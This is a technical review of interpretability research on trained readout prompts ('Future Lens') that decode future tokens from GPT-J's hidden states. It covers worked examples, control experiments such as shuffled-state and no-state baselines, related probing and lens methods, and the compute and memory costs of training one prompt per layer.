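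### Reading "Marty McFly from" layer by layer

Pal and colleagues turned the readout prompts into a display, which they also call the Future Lens. Their example is "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". The display has 140 cells, one for the hidden state of each of the five tokens at each of the 28 layers. To fill a cell, they transplant its hidden state to the end of the readout prompt for that layer and let the model generate four tokens. A darker cell means the model was more confident on average.

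The later tokens here follow the reader's own predictions, whereas in the accuracy tests they followed GPT-J's original output. The rows below come from Pal and colleagues' display, with ↵ marking one or more line breaks. Some tokens run together without a space.

| Layer | State at "y" | State at "Mc" | State at "Fly" | State at "from" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ring and the other | Leanaway from the | mer 1, 1 | Australia movie.↵ |
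| 10 | ellDonough, | Lean↵The | te Marty McFly | Australia movie "The |
| 13 | GreenbergDonough, | Lean↵The | movies Marty McFly | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | McDonough, | Bride↵The | movie Marty McFly | movie Back to the |
| 20 | ring Marty, and | Fly↵The | movie Marty McFly | movie Back to the |
| 24 | Mc and I'm | Fly↵The | arrives Marty McFly | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Mc and I'm | Fly↵The | 's↵The first | Back to the Future |
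| 28 | Mc and I'm | Fly.↵ | ↵ and the future | Back future.↵ |

The last column shows the readings at "from", where the model is about to continue the text. The early layers mostly give places, such as Oklahoma at layer 5 and Austria at layer 6, as one would expect after "from". The word "movie" first appears at layer 7, although Pal and colleagues put it "around Layer 6", which could be another result of the uncertain layer numbering. By layer 13 the reading is 'Boston movie "Back'. A lens for the next token would show only "Boston" here, with no sign that the hidden state had anything to do with a film. The film's full title appears at layer 25.

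The reading at layer 24 is better evidence than the full title, because "to the Future" is a likely continuation once the model has written "Back". It is an unlikely continuation of "1989", and the ten prompt vectors are the same for every text, so the phrase almost certainly came from the transplanted state.

Something similar happens at "y", where the model has read only "Marty". "Donough" is the second token in the readings from layer 10 to layer 19, but "Mc" doesn't appear in front of it until layer 17. Before that, the first token is something like "Greenberg" or "Walsh". The second half of "McDonough" is readable several layers before the first. At "Mc", the readings go through McAfee, McLean and McBride before settling on "Fly" at layer 19.

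Some cells are not forecasts. At "Fly", the readings from layer 10 to layer 24 end in "Marty McFly", the name GPT-J has just processed. The state at "Fly" contains this name, so it appears in the readings whether or not GPT-J was about to repeat it. Other phrases, such as "and the other", appear at several tokens and layers and are probably what the model produces when the state provides little information. The readings at "Mart" are mostly fragments of web code and don't resemble a continuation.

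The bottom row needs the most caution, because if the transplant takes place after the last layer, the state can influence only the first token of the reading. In that case, "Back" comes from the state at "from", but the "future" that follows can come only from the prompt and "Back".

When GPT-J reaches "from" in this example, the complete title "Back to the Future" appears at one of its 28 layers. At six others, "Back to the" follows a different first token, so the title is cut off at the fourth token. This supports a more modest claim than the one on Pal and colleagues' project page, which says that GPT-J "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future" at this point. Anyone using such a display should look for a phrase that persists over neighbouring layers at one token and is absent at other tokens, and then compare it with what the model writes.

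### What later researchers took up

Later work mostly adopted the linear version of the method. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it to compare a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with a version turned into an assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained linear probes on the states after layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B to predict tokens one, two and three steps beyond the next one. They used 100,000 tokens from the Pile and another 100,000 from a set of assistant conversations.

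Probes on the RLHF model predicted its future tokens more accurately than probes on the base model predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLHF models writing more predictable text. On their own output, these models give their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. A probe can therefore score higher even if the hidden state contains no more information than before, so the result doesn't show that RLHF makes a model look further ahead. When each model's states were used to predict the other's text, the base model's states predicted the RLHF model's tokens better than the other way round.

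Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how far ahead linear probes can predict tokens in newer models. They had one model each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 text sequences from the Pile, then trained probes to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead (N=7 in the numbering used here), the probes did no better at any layer than a unigram baseline, which uses only token frequencies.

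This limit applies to ordinary text and to linear probes. In rhyming couplets, the final rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, and Ma and Rui's probes predicted it from the state at the line break far better than they predicted ordinary text at the same distance. A trained prompt might also predict further ahead than a linear probe. On GPT-J it scored 46.9% at N=3, compared with 15.8% for the best linear map, though the supplied tokens account for some of that difference. Nobody appears to have tested trained prompts at N=7.

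Ma and Rui then checked whether the models use the rhyme information at the line break by replacing the state there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new state changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In every other model they tested, it had almost no effect, even where the probes could read the rhyme well. A successful reading, by probe or by prompt, is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the reading shows. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) likewise tests separately whether future events in a story can be decoded and whether changing the states changes the story.

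*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a state would contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. In the Madison Square Garden example, a representation of New York City as a whole would help the model produce "New" and would make "York" readable as a side effect.

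Wu and colleagues tested this by training models in which errors on later tokens could not affect the computation at earlier ones, so training did not reward pre-caching. For a small GPT-2, this raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what a small model's states contain about the future. But the restriction raised the loss more in larger models, and the increase was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-J is about twice that size, so the later tokens readable from its states could come from pre-caching or breadcrumbs, and the accuracies of the readout prompts don't distinguish between the two.

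Both probes and readout prompts are also limited because the experimenter has to choose in advance how far ahead to look. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier studies of planning. The researchers instead search a model's internal features for any that point to a later word, then suppress them to see whether that word and the tokens leading up to it change. By this test, Gemma-2-2B planned ahead in some programming tasks but not in a rhyming couplet.

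None of these studies trained a readout prompt. A brief literature search found no repeat of the trained-prompt experiment on a newer model, though one may exist. The accuracies in this section therefore come from a single model, mostly English text and 1,000 test positions. Pal and colleagues list the single model and the mostly English text as limitations, along with the lack of stronger baselines and the maximum lookahead of N=3.

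## Testing whether the prompt reads the state or supplies the answer

A reading run can produce "York" without getting it from the hidden state. The supplied token "New" already makes "York" likely, training may have fitted the prompt vectors to common continuations, and the frozen model's weights encode the location of Madison Square Garden. Precision@1 counts a correct token as a success wherever it came from, so each of these sources needs its own test.

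### Supplied tokens and the no-state control

Both kinds of prompt receive supplied tokens, but the linear maps do not, and the scores that Pal and colleagues report reflect this difference. From N=1 to N=3, the better linear map's score falls from 29.2% to 15.8%, while the fixed prompt's rises from 20.8% to 36.5%. The fixed prompt is untrained and reads the same states as the linear map. Only the number of tokens supplied to it changes, from one to three.

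These tokens make the next token easier to guess, but they also give the model more positions from which to attend to the transplanted state, so some of the rise could come from better reading. Whether the readout prompt's advantage appears to grow with distance therefore depends on the comparison. From N=1 to N=3, its lead over the better linear map grows from 19.2 points to 31.1, while its lead over the fixed prompt, which has the same tokens, shrinks from 27.6 points to 10.4.

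Running the no-state control on both kinds of prompt would complete a two-by-two design of which Pal and colleagues report one column:

| Precision@1 at N=1 | With the source state | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readout prompt | 48.4% | not reported |
| Fixed prompt | 20.8% | not reported |

The published gap of 27.6 points between the two prompts could come mostly from better guessing or mostly from better reading of the state. If the missing scores were 35% for the readout prompt and 10% for the fixed prompt, the state would add 13.4 points to the readout prompt and 10.8 to the fixed prompt, so nearly all the gain from training would come from better guessing. If they were 15% and 10%, the state would add 33.4 points to the readout prompt, and most of the gain would come from reading the state better.

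The experimenter has to decide what occupies position M when the source state doesn't. There are four reasonable choices:

- Keep the state that the model computes there itself. This is the easiest, but training always replaced that state, so the prompt may score unfairly low without the transplant and make the source state look more useful than it is.
- Insert a state from an unrelated text. This is a real state from the right layer, but it may pull the output towards the other text.
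- Insert the average of many states from the same layer. The average favours no particular text, though it may not resemble any state the model would produce.
- Train a second prompt with no transplant, on the same texts and with the same settings. Its score estimates the best that ten vectors can do with the supplied tokens alone.

The separately trained prompt is the fairest control. It is trained without a transplant, so it doesn't belong to any layer, and one training run covers all 28. For N≥1, even that run may be unnecessary. A transplant after the last layer cannot affect later tokens, so the readout prompt for layer 28 already works without the state. Pal and colleagues plot accuracy for every layer, and the last point on their N=1 curve for the readout prompts should be close to the control's score, though they don't use it as a control. Their layer numbering is uncertain, so the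 prompt at that point may still be able to attend to the state in one layer.

Pal and colleagues include a bigram baseline, which shows how well simple token statistics predict at N=1, but they give no equivalent for N=2 or N=3, which would require counting longer sequences. Their fixed prompts show that the state and the supplied tokens are not enough without training, and their linear maps show how much a reader can recover without the later layers. They report no runs without the state or with another text's state, and they report neither of the two tests described next, the random-model control and the control task.

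### What a prompt can learn from its training data

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined a similar problem in prompts that retrieve facts. They used BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, and trained a separate soft prompt for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each prompt had up to 800 training examples, none of which appeared in the test. Hand-written prompts retrieved 31.1% of the test facts, and the best trained prompts retrieved 48.6%.

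BERT may know fewer than 48.6% of the facts, because the training examples contain clues to the test answers. Zhong and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could use these clues to answer many of the questions without BERT. One that always gave the most common answer for the relation scored 17.3%. A naive Bayes classifier, which learns which words in a name go with which answers, scored 24.6% overall and 62.0% on the relation "manufacturer", where it could learn to answer "Chevrolet" for the Chevrolet Impala.

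To test whether soft prompts exploit such patterns too, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained the prompts again. A random network stores no facts, so every correct answer must come from the training data. The prompts still produced correct answers for a non-trivial number of facts. In a milder version, the researchers randomised only the input embeddings. They note that prompts are harder to train on a random network, so this control may underestimate what a prompt can learn. They therefore also trained all the weights of a randomised BERT on the same examples.

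They also used the controls to divide the test facts into easy ones, which a random control gets right, and hard ones. Their trained prompts beat earlier methods on both, so part of the improvement probably came from BERT. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still calls it unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the models they test.

A readout prompt can learn regularities in its training data, though not facts about Dante. At N=1, 64.3% of GPT-J's predicted tokens in the test set have fewer than four characters and 17.3% are punctuation. The prompt can also learn the contexts in which the supplied tokens usually occur. "New" in the middle of a passage has different likely continuations from "New" immediately after the opening quotation mark of a fixed prompt. A trained prompt would improve the guesses just by making the reading run resemble ordinary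 text from the Pile, and this might account for some of its lead.

The random-model control needs changes to fit this setting. Zhong and colleagues could score a random network against known facts, but a readout prompt has to match the model's own output, and a random GPT-J outputs noise. The target distribution must therefore still come from the trained model. That leaves two runs that could use random weights.

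Randomising the reading run tests whether ten vectors can learn the token frequencies by themselves, but the test is weak because it also removes the model's knowledge of English, which is the more likely source of good guesses. Randomising the source run is more informative, because the state still depends on the words of the source text but contains nothing the trained layers computed. If a prompt trained on such states scored almost as well as the original, the original result would depend little on GPT-J's computation. The random states should first be rescaled to the usual size, since the prompt might otherwise fail from their size alone.

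### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for the same concern. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, for instance to label words as nouns or verbs. If it labels "walk" correctly, the state may encode the word's grammatical role, or the probe may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb.

A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps this label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might be a preposition throughout. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on these labels and computes

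selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so Hewitt and Liang attribute success on the control task to the probe itself. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as evidence that the states encode the property. When selectivity is low, it is unclear whether the probe used the property or something incidental. Researchers still use selectivity, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

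Selectivity can give odd results when the reader is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task doesn't depend on the representations if the labels are random. A probe can still look up a word's random label if the representation identifies the word.

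*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism of control tasks. Each word keeps one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, which makes the task not much like a natural language task. The paper proposes using a control function instead, which leaves the task unchanged and removes information from the representation.

A literal version of the control task would make a readout prompt look better than it should. Each supplied token would get a random target, so that "New" always leads to "lamp". The prompt would have to override the frozen model's expectations for thousands of tokens with only 40,960 numbers, and it would probably fail. Its selectivity would then be close to its full score of 48.4 points. But that result would be misleading, because random targets remove what makes guessing easy in the original task, where GPT-J can already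 predict what tends to follow "New".

The within-position control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* is a better example to follow. The paper's probes predict whether a state taken from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

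For readout prompts, the information to preserve is in the supplied tokens. The control can therefore work like this:

1. Group the source texts by their supplied tokens, so that all the texts continuing with "New" are together.
2. Exchange the hidden states at random within each group. Leave the supplied tokens and the target distributions where they are.
3. Train a new prompt on the shuffled data with the original settings.
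4. Score it on test data shuffled in the same way, and subtract the result from the original prompt's score.

Suppose that 100 test texts continue with "New", and that GPT-J then predicts "York" in 60 of them, "Jersey" in 25 and "Zealand" in 15. A prompt trained on shuffled states can do little better than always answering "York", which is right 60% of the time. If the original prompt gets 85 right, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. The 40 texts where GPT-J predicts "Jersey" or "Zealand" correspond to Zhong and colleagues' hard facts. If 30 of the 85 correct answers are for these texts, the prompt reads the state correctly in 75% of the cases where guessing "York" fails.

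Grouping by the last token of the source text as well would show what the state contains beyond that token's identity. But the groups would be much smaller, and a group with one member can't be shuffled. Rare supplied tokens may already have this problem with 10,000 training positions, so the experimenter would have to collect more text or limit the test to common tokens.

### The skip-ahead objection

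Even a prompt that passes these tests may give a poor account of what the state represents. Suppose the state at "in" after layer 5 identifies the arena but contains nothing about its location. The 23 layers that remain in the reading run may be able to derive "New York" from the arena alone. The answer would then depend on the source state, even though that state doesn't contain it.

This is a version of an objection that researchers have raised against the tuned lens. It comes from work on the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced. Instead of training a reader to predict the output, the Jacobian lens measures how small changes to a hidden state would affect the model's final states. For layer l, it computes

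Jₗ = average of ∂h[t′, L] / ∂h[t, l]

where h[t, l] is the state at position t after layer l, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix takes the place of all the layers after l:

JacobianLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Jₗhₗ)

The formula has the same form as the tuned lens without its added vector, but the matrix is computed from the model's derivatives. Averaging over many texts is meant to show what a state generally makes the model likely to say, now or later, and to suppress effects specific to one context. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings switched to the next token only in the last few layers.

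*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection that a tuned lens can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations because it is trained to recover the model's eventual output. Such training would do little to make the lens show "halfway" if it could already predict the next number.

Readout prompts are probably more likely than tuned lenses to supply the answer instead of reading it from the state. A tuned lens can apply only a linear map and the decoder to the state, while a readout prompt can use all the remaining layers. The problem should be worst for early layers, because most of the model's computation comes after them.

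The reply is that Pal and colleagues' stated aim is prediction, so for their purpose it makes no difference whether "York" is in the state or the later layers infer it. Pettyjohn and colleagues likewise regard the two approaches as complementary, with the Jacobian lens showing what a state locally represents and a predictive lens showing what the model will go on to produce. This reply supports the conclusion that the state is enough for GPT-J to produce "York", but not the stronger conclusion that the state represents "York".

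Questions with an intermediate step, such as the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, can help separate these conclusions. If the readout prompt for some layer gives "euro" while the Jacobian lens gives "France", the model probably did the second step during the reading run. The comparison is limited because the basic Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens also averages over later positions, so its readings don't show whether "York" is due one token ahead or ten.

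### Knowledge in the state and knowledge in the reader

A reading model that can infer an answer may also infer a wrong one from what it learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, focusing on methods that use a language model to answer questions about hidden states. They call information privileged if one can obtain it only by looking inside the model, not from the input text.

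The tests covered two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes transplants a single hidden state into a reading model that has had no special training. LIT passes all the hidden states of a layer to a specially trained reading model. The questions covered six subjects, including the currencies of countries and the sports of athletes. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question, but no hidden states.

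| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method had a higher average than the model that saw only the text. Patchscopes scored well below that model, even though it was allowed one attempt for each layer of the reading model and was marked correct if any attempt was right.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This approach matched LIT on most subjects when given all the states of a layer, and matched Patchscopes on about half of them when given a single state. It did much worse on athletes' sports, where the best reconstruction scored 0.49 and Patchscopes scored 0.73. A method could therefore do well on many of these questions by recovering the input words and answering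 from general knowledge.

Their most direct test used invented people. They fine-tuned the source model on biographies that gave each person's country, favourite food and other details, but did not train the reading model on them. A correct answer should therefore come only from the source model's states. In the first version, the invented facts fitted common associations with each name, and LIT identified the country with an accuracy of 0.72. But the text-only model, which was not trained on the biographies either, reached 0.36 from the names alone.

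When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, LIT scored no more than 0.08 on any of the five kinds of favourite, which ranged from food to board games. Patchscopes reached 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, which the researchers attributed to its many attempts at a small set of possible answers. The reading model's answers also matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the source model had learned. Both methods scored zero throughout when the names and attributes were made up.

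However, the states did contain some information about the made-up attributes. In a follow-up with about ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe identified the correct answer 25% of the time, compared with 10% for chance. Both methods still scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had now trained LIT's reading model on biographies from the same invented world.

Li and colleagues count Pal and colleagues' method as part of the same family but did not test it. Their results do not carry over to it directly, because they concern question answering, and the experiments with invented people depend on a difference in knowledge between the source model and the reading model. A readout prompt uses the same frozen GPT-J for both runs, so the reader's knowledge cannot conflict with the source model's. The reader can still add knowledge that the state does not contain, which is the skip-ahead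 problem again.

Two of their tests are easy to adapt. The text-only comparison needs only one change, which is to give GPT-J just the last few tokens of the source text, followed by the supplied tokens, because it would reproduce its own output perfectly if given the whole text. If the last four tokens were enough to match the readout prompt's accuracy, the state would be about as useful as those four tokens for predicting the output.

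In the other test, one fine-tunes a copy of GPT-J to continue "Zelm Harrow lives in" with the name of an invented town, then inserts the copy's state at "in" into a reading run on the original model. The town was not in the original's training data, so if the original completes the name more often with the inserted state than without it, the information must have come from the state. The fine-tuning should be light so that the copy's states stay in a format the original can use.

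### Inspecting the trained vectors

It would be simpler to look at the ten vectors and see what they make the model do. The oldest approach is to look up the words nearest to a prompt's vectors in the embedding table. Lester and colleagues did this and found clusters of related words, but when Pal tried to turn a readout prompt back into words, the result was gibberish.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) showed why neither outcome means much. It hypothesizes that for any text, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest words and performs almost as well as the best prompt. Later researchers accept that effective prompts can map to arbitrary or even contradictory text. A readout prompt whose nearest words were "repeat the phrase stored here" might therefore do something else.

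Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, set two conditions for a readable version of a prompt. It should be faithful, meaning that it has much the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. Replacing the vectors with their nearest words meets neither condition, as the result is gibberish and loses the whole performance gain. Patel and colleagues then tried to train prompts made of real words for both accuracy and fluency, measuring fluency by another language model's perplexity. On a task of classifying film reviews, a five-word prompt scored 81% when they trained for accuracy alone. With a small weight on fluency, the score was 71% and the prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", so low perplexity evidently does not guarantee that a prompt makes sense.

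Another approach is to have the model describe the soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduced InSPEcT, which runs the model on a soft prompt and inserts the resulting states into a second run. The input to the second run lists descriptions of other tasks and leaves a gap for the new one. This is much like reading with a fixed prompt, applied to the states of a soft prompt. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

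The descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. The descriptions could also reveal unwanted shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. When such a word appeared in a description, the model's predictions tended to favour the corresponding answer.

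InSPEcT depends heavily on which layer the states come from and which layer receives them. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of the 1,024 layer combinations in Llama 3.1 8B gave nonsense, and searching them took about 25 minutes per task. They instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using hundreds of soft prompts paired with written instructions for the same tasks. To test faithfulness, they used the translations as prompts. The translations retained about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

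Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. This is a serious limitation for a readout prompt, because we already know the task from writing the training objective. We don't know whether the vectors help the model read the state or guess without it, and a correct description such as "predict the next word" would fit both cases.

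It may be possible to train vectors that are easier to describe from the start. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a blog post, describes training four-vector prompts on Gemma 3 4B, including one meant to reproduce the effect of the instruction "Be concise". When trained in the usual way, in front of the user's message, this prompt closed 97% of the gap in KL divergence between the model with and without the instruction. But when the model was asked what the prompt meant, it gave muddled answers such as "Rewrite".

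The author then trained the vectors inside short sentence frames, such as "Be ___" and "You should ___", switching between frames during training. This version closed 99% of the gap, and the model described it as "Be concise". When the target was a literary style, the framed version closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. Some of the model's descriptions of the framed version were apt, such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but others named people who do not exist. The author tested only a few targets on one small model and calls the evidence preliminary.

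A readout prompt could use a similar frame, with ordinary words around the trained vectors and the transplant still at the last position. Nobody appears to have tried this. If the model could then describe the vectors, its description would be a hypothesis about how they work, and would still need to be tested with the no-state control.

### Controls in order of cost

The costs below are for N≥1 and assume that the readout prompts already exist.

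| Control | Extra work | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the last layer's readout prompt | None, if every layer has a prompt | Guessing from the supplied tokens |
| Counts of which tokens follow the supplied ones | Counting in a large set of texts | Simple token statistics |
| Same prompt with its own state, an average state or another text's state | One test pass each | Whether the output depends on the source state |
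| Model given only the last few tokens of the source text | One test pass per length | How much plain text would do as well |
| New prompt trained without a transplant | One training run for all layers | Guessing, including what training adds to it |
| New prompt trained on states shuffled among texts with the same supplied tokens | One training run per layer | Whether the state adds information about its own text |
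| New prompt trained on states from a random model | One training run per layer | Whether the trained layers' work matters |
| Planted facts | Fine-tuning a copy of the model | Whether an answer unknown to the reader can come from the state |
| Jacobian lens at the same layer | About 4.1 million backward passes for GPT-J with 1,000 texts, which cover all layers | Whether the reader has skipped ahead |

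All the readers are tested on the same positions, so their results should be compared position by position. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, compares two readers by counting only the positions where one is right and the other is wrong.

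## What it costs to train one prompt for every layer

Reading all 28 layers of GPT-J takes 28 readout prompts, and the shuffled-state control takes another 28. These prompts have few trained parameters, but the computation, memory and experimenter's time they require depend on the size of the frozen model and the number of layers.

### Trained parameters

At 40,960 trained values each, the 28 prompts have about 1.15 million between them. Pal and colleagues trained prompts for four lookaheads, which makes 112 prompts in all, the same as the number of linear maps of each kind:

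| Reader | Values in one | Values in 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Readout prompt | 40,960 | 4.6 million |
| Linear map to the hidden state | 16.8 million | 1.9 billion |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 206 million | 23 billion |

Together, the maps to the vocabulary are almost four times the size of GPT-J. Belrose and colleagues avoided this design for the tuned lens. They found that learning a new unembedding for each layer took considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

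### Computation

Each training step adjusts 40,960 numbers, but working out how to adjust them requires a forward and a backward pass through all of GPT-J. A rough estimate needs a few assumptions:

- The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition.
- The backward pass takes two more. Ordinary training takes four, because it also computes a gradient for every weight, which a frozen model doesn't need.
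- GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, a reading run at N=1 has 11 tokens, and a source text has 518 tokens on average.
- The experimenter uses each of the 10,000 examples once.

This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the work at these lengths. One pass over the data for one layer then costs

11 tokens × 10,000 examples × 6 × 10⁹ parameters × 4 operations = 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

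and 7.4 × 10¹⁶ for all 28 layers. The source runs need no backward pass, but the texts are much longer. Running them once costs 518 × 10,000 × 6 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, almost as much as the reading runs for all the layers together. Running them again for every layer costs 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

The assumption about the backward pass implies that training a prompt takes four operations where training the whole model takes six, so it should be 1.5 times as fast. Measurements on ordinary soft prompts support this. In *Late Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured a speedup of 1.5 times for RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, and 1.7 times for GPT-2 Large. For RoBERTa-large, the number of trained values fell by a factor of about 17,000.

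The same estimate for a larger model uses the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and keeps the texts and the prompt length the same:

| | GPT-J | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained values, one prompt | 40,960 | 81,920 |
| Trained values, all layers | 1.15 million | 6.6 million |
| Reading runs, one layer | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Reading runs, all layers | 7.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
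| Source runs, once | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Source runs, repeated for each layer | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Stored source states at 16 bits | 2.3 GB | 13.1 GB |
| Model weights at 16 bits | 12 GB | 140 GB |

The larger model's reading runs take 33 times as much compute because it has about 12 times as many parameters and nearly three times as many layers to train prompts for.

On a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the reading runs for all of GPT-J's layers take about 12 minutes per pass over the data, and those for the 70B model take nearly seven hours. Repeating the source runs for each layer adds almost five hours for GPT-J and nearly a week for the 70B model. Pal and colleagues don't report how many passes they made, so their experiment could have needed many times the computation of a single pass. The times also assume large batches, because a GPU that processes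 only a few short reading runs at once spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory.

### Memory

The prompts' trained parameters themselves take almost no memory. Pettyjohn and colleagues count 12 bytes for each trained parameter, which covers its value, its gradient and the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser. By this count, all 28 prompts for GPT-J need about 14 MB. The 112 linear maps to hidden states would need 22.5 GB if trained together, though an experimenter could train them one at a time.

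The frozen model takes up most of the memory, with 12 GB for GPT-J and 140 GB for the 70B model. Holding the 70B model's weights alone requires at least four 40 GB GPUs.

The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and this is where soft prompts save less than their size suggests. In Liu and colleagues' measurements on inputs of 256 tokens, training a prompt took 17.8 GB and training all of RoBERTa-large took 23.5 GB, a saving of 24%. (Their introduction gives 29.8%, which in their table is the figure for a different method.)

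Reading runs are far shorter. The hidden states of one 11-token run through GPT-J take up 2.5 MB at 16 bits. If the other intermediate results take up another 20 times that, a batch of 32 runs needs less than 2 GB, so a single 24 GB GPU should be enough for GPT-J.

### The experimenter's time

A low score can mean that the prompt trained badly or that the layer contains little about later tokens. Either could explain a dip at layer 9 of GPT-J, and telling them apart takes several training runs from different random starts. Three starts for each of GPT-J's 28 layers make 84 runs. Repeating them for the shuffled-state control brings the total to 168, and a model with 80 layers would need 480.

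For GPT-J, one pass of all 168 runs takes only about 75 minutes at the assumed speed. Someone still has to choose learning rates, decide when each run has converged and find the runs that failed. This can take much longer than the training, and a faster GPU doesn't help. Scripts can do some of this work, such as stopping each run when its loss on held-out texts stops falling and listing any layer whose score is far from the scores of both neighbouring layers.

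A set of lenses is easier to manage because one run can train all of them, using the same forward pass for every lens. Each readout prompt needs separate reading runs, with the transplant at that prompt's layer.

### Trained lenses in 2026

The tuned lens has the opposite trade-off. Training it requires backpropagation only through the decoder, not through the model's layers, but the size of each matrix is the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn and colleagues designed a system called OmniLens to make lenses practical for large models. It reduces the number of trained parameters and the memory needed for the loss.

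To reduce the parameters, OmniLens replaces the full matrix of the tuned lens with

A = I + (α/r) B C

where I is the identity matrix, C has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, d is the model's width and α is a fixed scale. The product BC can change the state in at most r independent directions. With its added vector, such a lens has 2dr + d trained values instead of d² + d. For a width of 8,192 and the default r of 64, that is 1.06 million instead of 67.1 million, a saving of 98.4%.

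On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared lenses of different ranks with full-sized ones. The average KL divergence from the model's output was 0.600 at rank 64 and 0.543 for the full-sized lenses, and the earliest layers were the hardest to match. The rank-64 lenses came this close only because they were trained at that rank. Cutting a full-sized lens down to rank 64 after training raised the divergence at the final layer by 54%, while a lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-sized one.

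The other saving comes from computing the loss over fewer vocabulary items. Full KL divergence requires a score for every vocabulary item at every token position. A version called Top-k compares only the k tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and rescales both distributions so that the probabilities of these tokens sum to one. This changes what the lens learns, because the loss now depends only on the ratios among those k tokens. In the three-token example, the model gives "New" 0.70, "Manhattan" 0.20 and "the" 0.10. With k = 2, a lens that gives them 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 has a loss of zero, because it has the right ratio of "New" to "Manhattan", even though its top token is "the".

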